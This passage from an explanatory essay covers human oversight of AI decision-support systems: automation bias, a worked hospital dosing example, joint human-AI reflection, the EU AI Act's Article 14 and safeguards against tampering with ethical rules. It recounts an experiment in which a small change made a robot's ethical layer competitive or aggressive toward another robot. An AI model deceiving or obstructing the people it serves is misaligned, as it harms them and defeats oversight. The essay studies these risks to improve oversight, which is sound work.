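Gaube and colleagues list the conditions this loop needs to work. The relevant information must reach the overseers, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and some action that would help in the time available. The paged doctor could have full authority and still fail because the kidney value is on another screen, or because the pharmacy has closed and she can't get a different drug.

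The group turned the framework into a template for documenting oversight and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring template showed that two officially appointed overseers might each leave the job to the other. This result is useful, but the framework's own designers completed the templates as a paper exercise and did not measure whether oversight improved afterwards.

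### How well do people judge escalated cases?

Gaube and colleagues review research that gives designers little reason to assume that a person will catch what the software flags. In some studies, human overseers missed wrong outputs or failed to intervene effectively, and in others they introduced errors and biases of their own. People find it hard to stay alert during long periods of passive monitoring. They also tend to rely too readily on automated advice (automation bias), and employers may encourage this by rewarding staff for accepting outputs quickly.

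Explanations do not reliably protect people from incorrect AI advice. The review cites a 2024 study by Cecil and colleagues in which explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect advice on choosing job candidates. Experience may not help for long either, because people who leave a task to AI get less practice at it. As evidence that skills decline, Gaube and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies.

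The review doesn't give rates for these failures, and a rate measured with one tool and one team would be a poor guide to another. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a hospital's own rates would matter. Suppose 50 of 1,000 orders are wrong and the supervisor sends the doctor 39 justified warnings and 209 false ones, as the judge did in the earlier calculation. A careful doctor corrects 90 percent of the wrong orders she reviews and mistakenly changes 5 percent of the sound ones. A doctor with alarm fatigue has seen so many false warnings that she gives only one in five the same care and approves the rest unread. A doctor who over-relies on the supervisor lowers the dose after every warning, which corrects the wrong orders but spoils the sound ones.

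| Doctor | Wrong orders corrected | Sound orders spoiled | Wrong orders that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor or review | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Careful | 35 | 10 | 25 |
| Alarm fatigue | 7 | 2 | 45 |
| Over-reliance | 39 | 209 | 220 |

The same supervisor halves the number of wrong orders with one doctor and more than quadruples it with another, but a test of the software alone would give the supervisor the same score in every row.

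A supervisor that detects fewer errors can be the better choice. Suppose one flags only 60 percent of the wrong orders and 2 percent of the sound ones, so that it sends 49 warnings instead of 248. With the careful doctor, 24 wrong orders remain, about the same as before, and she is much more likely to stay careful. With the over-reliant doctor, 39 remain instead of 220.

Reviewing 248 warnings at three minutes each would take more than 12 hours. If one doctor had to handle them all in a night shift and missed a fatal overdose, the hospital's records would show that she approved it. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make individual overseers into scapegoats, because they are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Tracing responsibility for the error would lead beyond her to whoever chose the supervisor's threshold and the number of doctors on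 duty.

### Reflecting together

Instead of receiving a stream of finished cases, people can help decide what the system should look for. In *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023) propose a design in which a person and an AI agent reflect together on a value such as fairness. They adapt a loop from self-managing software, in which a program uses a shared store of knowledge to monitor a system, analyse the data, plan a change and execute it. The loop's inventors wanted to relieve people of this work, but Jonker and colleagues put people back into every step that has moral implications.

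The knowledge store follows the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles and judgements about particular cases until the two agree. It holds moral principles, perhaps as rules or measurable indicators, and moral judgements, perhaps as past decisions that people found acceptable. It also holds background theories, such as what psychologists know about the limits of human decision-making.

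Either partner can report a problem during monitoring. During analysis, each explains its concerns to the other and checks that the other has understood them. They then plan a change together, but the person has the final say, and the system logs the reasoning. The plan must specify how they will check the results of the change.

Jonker and colleagues illustrate the loop with a hypothetical negotiation assistant. A well-off user wants a fair deal with a poorer opponent and chooses the principle that whoever needs more should get more. The assistant could instead have applied equality. One version of equality selects, from the deals that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other, the deal a with the highest value of

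min(u₁(a), u₂(a))

where u₁ and u₂ are the benefits to the two sides on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose deal A gives each side 0.7, and deal B gives the user 0.5 and the opponent 0.85. Equality selects A because its lower value is 0.7, but the user offers B.

The opponent rejects the offer. The assistant reports that the offer favoured the opponent, who seems to be aiming for equal benefits. It can't explain why, so the user asks and learns that the generous offer hurt the opponent's pride. The user then adds a side job that the opponent could do. The new deal can satisfy both ideas of fairness if the job is worth enough to the user, and is little enough trouble for the opponent, to bring both to 0.8.

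This example divides the work sensibly, since the software detects a pattern in the bids and the person finds out what it means. But nobody has tested the assistant, and a negotiation leaves time for conversation. Jonker and colleagues acknowledge that a person can't reflect on each of the thousands of records a fraud detector may process every second, and that people may lose concentration if moral questions rarely arise. In the hospital, joint reflection would suit a monthly review of the dosing rules much better than a blocked order at 3 a.m.

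### Turning the layer against people

If people can change what a supervisor aims for, someone with bad intentions may be able to change it too. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) examined this risk with the Ethical Layer they had built for small humanoid robots. They based the experiment on a shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball, but replaced the cups with two large buttons on the floor. One robot, standing in for a person, didn't know which button would bring a reward, but the other, the assistant, did.

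As in their earlier experiments, the layer worked out where the stand-in was heading and predicted the outcome of each possible action. This time it had five options: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either one.

The assistant was originally helpful. When the stand-in headed for the wrong button, the assistant waved its arms to direct it to the right one, and otherwise didn't interfere. The researchers then made a small change to the part of the program that evaluates outcomes, and the assistant became competitive, going to the rewarded button itself and getting in the stand-in's way. Another small change made it aggressive. It directed the stand-in away from the right button and did nothing when the stand-in was already heading for the wrong one, although it gained nothing from the stand-in's loss.

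The stand-in followed the assistant's directions, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily an assistant could mislead a real person. It does show that a layer needs the same predictions to harm someone as to protect them. Better predictions about people would therefore make a well-run layer more protective and a corrupted one more dangerous.

Vanderelst and Winfield considered safeguards against three risks. A dishonest manufacturer might build in behaviour that exploits customers. They saw no technical defence against this, but thought ethical standards and the fear of exposure would discourage it. Users or support engineers might choose harmful settings, by mistake or on purpose, so the safest robot would have ethical rules that neither group could adjust. Hackers might still alter these rules. A manufacturer could encrypt the rules, or require the robot to verify them with a secure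 server and switch off its ethical layer if the check failed. Determined attackers could get around both measures by stealing the keys.

They concluded that the risk raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. That conclusion applies most strongly to a layer that can choose and start actions, as theirs could, and less to a supervisor that can only block orders and page a doctor.

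The proposed response to a failed check, switching off the supervisor, also wouldn't suit every system. A robot without its ethical layer falls back on its ordinary controller, which may be acceptable in a laboratory. But a dosing system without its supervisor would leave the network unchecked, so it should stop issuing orders and call a doctor instead.

Vanderelst and Winfield argue that explicit ethical rules are especially attractive to attackers because a few rules determine so much of the robot's behaviour. Readable supervisors are useful for the same reason. If a pharmacist can correct every future order by changing one number, an intruder with her password can corrupt every future order the same way. Requiring two people to approve each change, as Arkin did for the laws of war, makes an attack harder and keeps the rules readable.

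### Whose values, and who may change them?

Fixed rules keep users from changing the layer's values, but somebody has to choose those values first. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition of meaningful human control requires a system to respond to human reasons but doesn't specify whose. They accept that a weapon that can't follow the laws of war meets the definition when a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack, because it serves her reasons and the responsibility traces back to her.

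In the hospital, a manager might raise the dose ceiling from 50 to 90 mg to reduce pages at night. If the manager understands the effects and accepts responsibility, the system can satisfy both conditions for meaningful human control. But the doctor has lost a protection she relied on, and nobody has asked the patients. Under meaningful human control, the hospital knows whom to hold responsible for the decision, but the decision may still be a bad one.

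The proposals differ on who should have control. For driverless cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would put the traffic rules set by a public authority, along with some unwritten conventions, ahead of a driver's own interpretation of them. Vanderelst and Winfield's fixed settings would leave the choice with the manufacturer, subject to regulation. Jonker and colleagues let the user select a principle and discuss it with the other side, because people can reasonably disagree about what fairness means.

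Who should set a value probably depends on what it protects. A dose ceiling protects patients from mistakes made on the ward, which is a good reason to let someone outside the ward set it. A patient should largely decide for herself how much drowsiness to accept for a faster recovery. But she can influence the supervisor only if the hospital gives her a way. Even in the negotiation example, the opponent's view of fairness affected the deal only because the user decided to ask.

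Tracking and tracing also conflict over whether the layer should learn its own norms. Jonker and colleagues point out that tracking favours adaptation, because a system must keep responding to people's reasons as circumstances change, while tracing favours stability, because people may no longer understand a system that has adapted by itself. They conclude that an agent shouldn't adapt without human collaboration, supervision or at least awareness. That condition would be hard to meet in the higher tiers of Lewis and Sarkadi's design, where the layer learns and rewrites its own models.

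Learning from people's decisions has a further weakness. Suppose the supervisor raises its ceiling whenever doctors repeatedly approve orders it has blocked. This is an improvement if the ceiling was too strict, but if the doctors are tired and no longer read the warnings, the supervisor learns to stop warning them. A fixed ceiling would keep blocking those orders, although it would also keep blocking correct ones if medical knowledge had changed.

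A hospital could combine the two by letting the supervisor propose a new ceiling and requiring a pharmacist to approve it. The pharmacist would receive perhaps one proposal a month, with the relevant cases attached, and could give it far more attention than a doctor can give to each of 248 pages. Some limits, such as the legal maximum dose, would stay outside the supervisor's control. Even those need a review date, because a limit that nobody reconsiders may eventually stop reflecting anyone's reasons.

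### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both.

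As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. That rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

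These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, shortly before they were originally due to start on 2 August. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products, so the later date would probably apply to a dosing program in a high-risk medical device.

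Article 14 covers much of what tracing requires, because it calls for people who understand the system's limits and can act on that understanding. It is weaker on over-reliance, since a doctor who understands automation bias may still accept the two-hundredth warning without reading it. Gaube and colleagues also note that regulators will struggle to test whether oversight is effective, because the criteria are hard to measure. A regulator could ask a hospital to add known errors to a sample of simulated orders and report how many its doctors catch during a normal shift.

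Meeting the requirement for a safe state also takes more than a stop button in this case, because a patient may be harmed if she gets no drug. The provider and the hospital would have to plan for a doctor to be available to take over her treatment.
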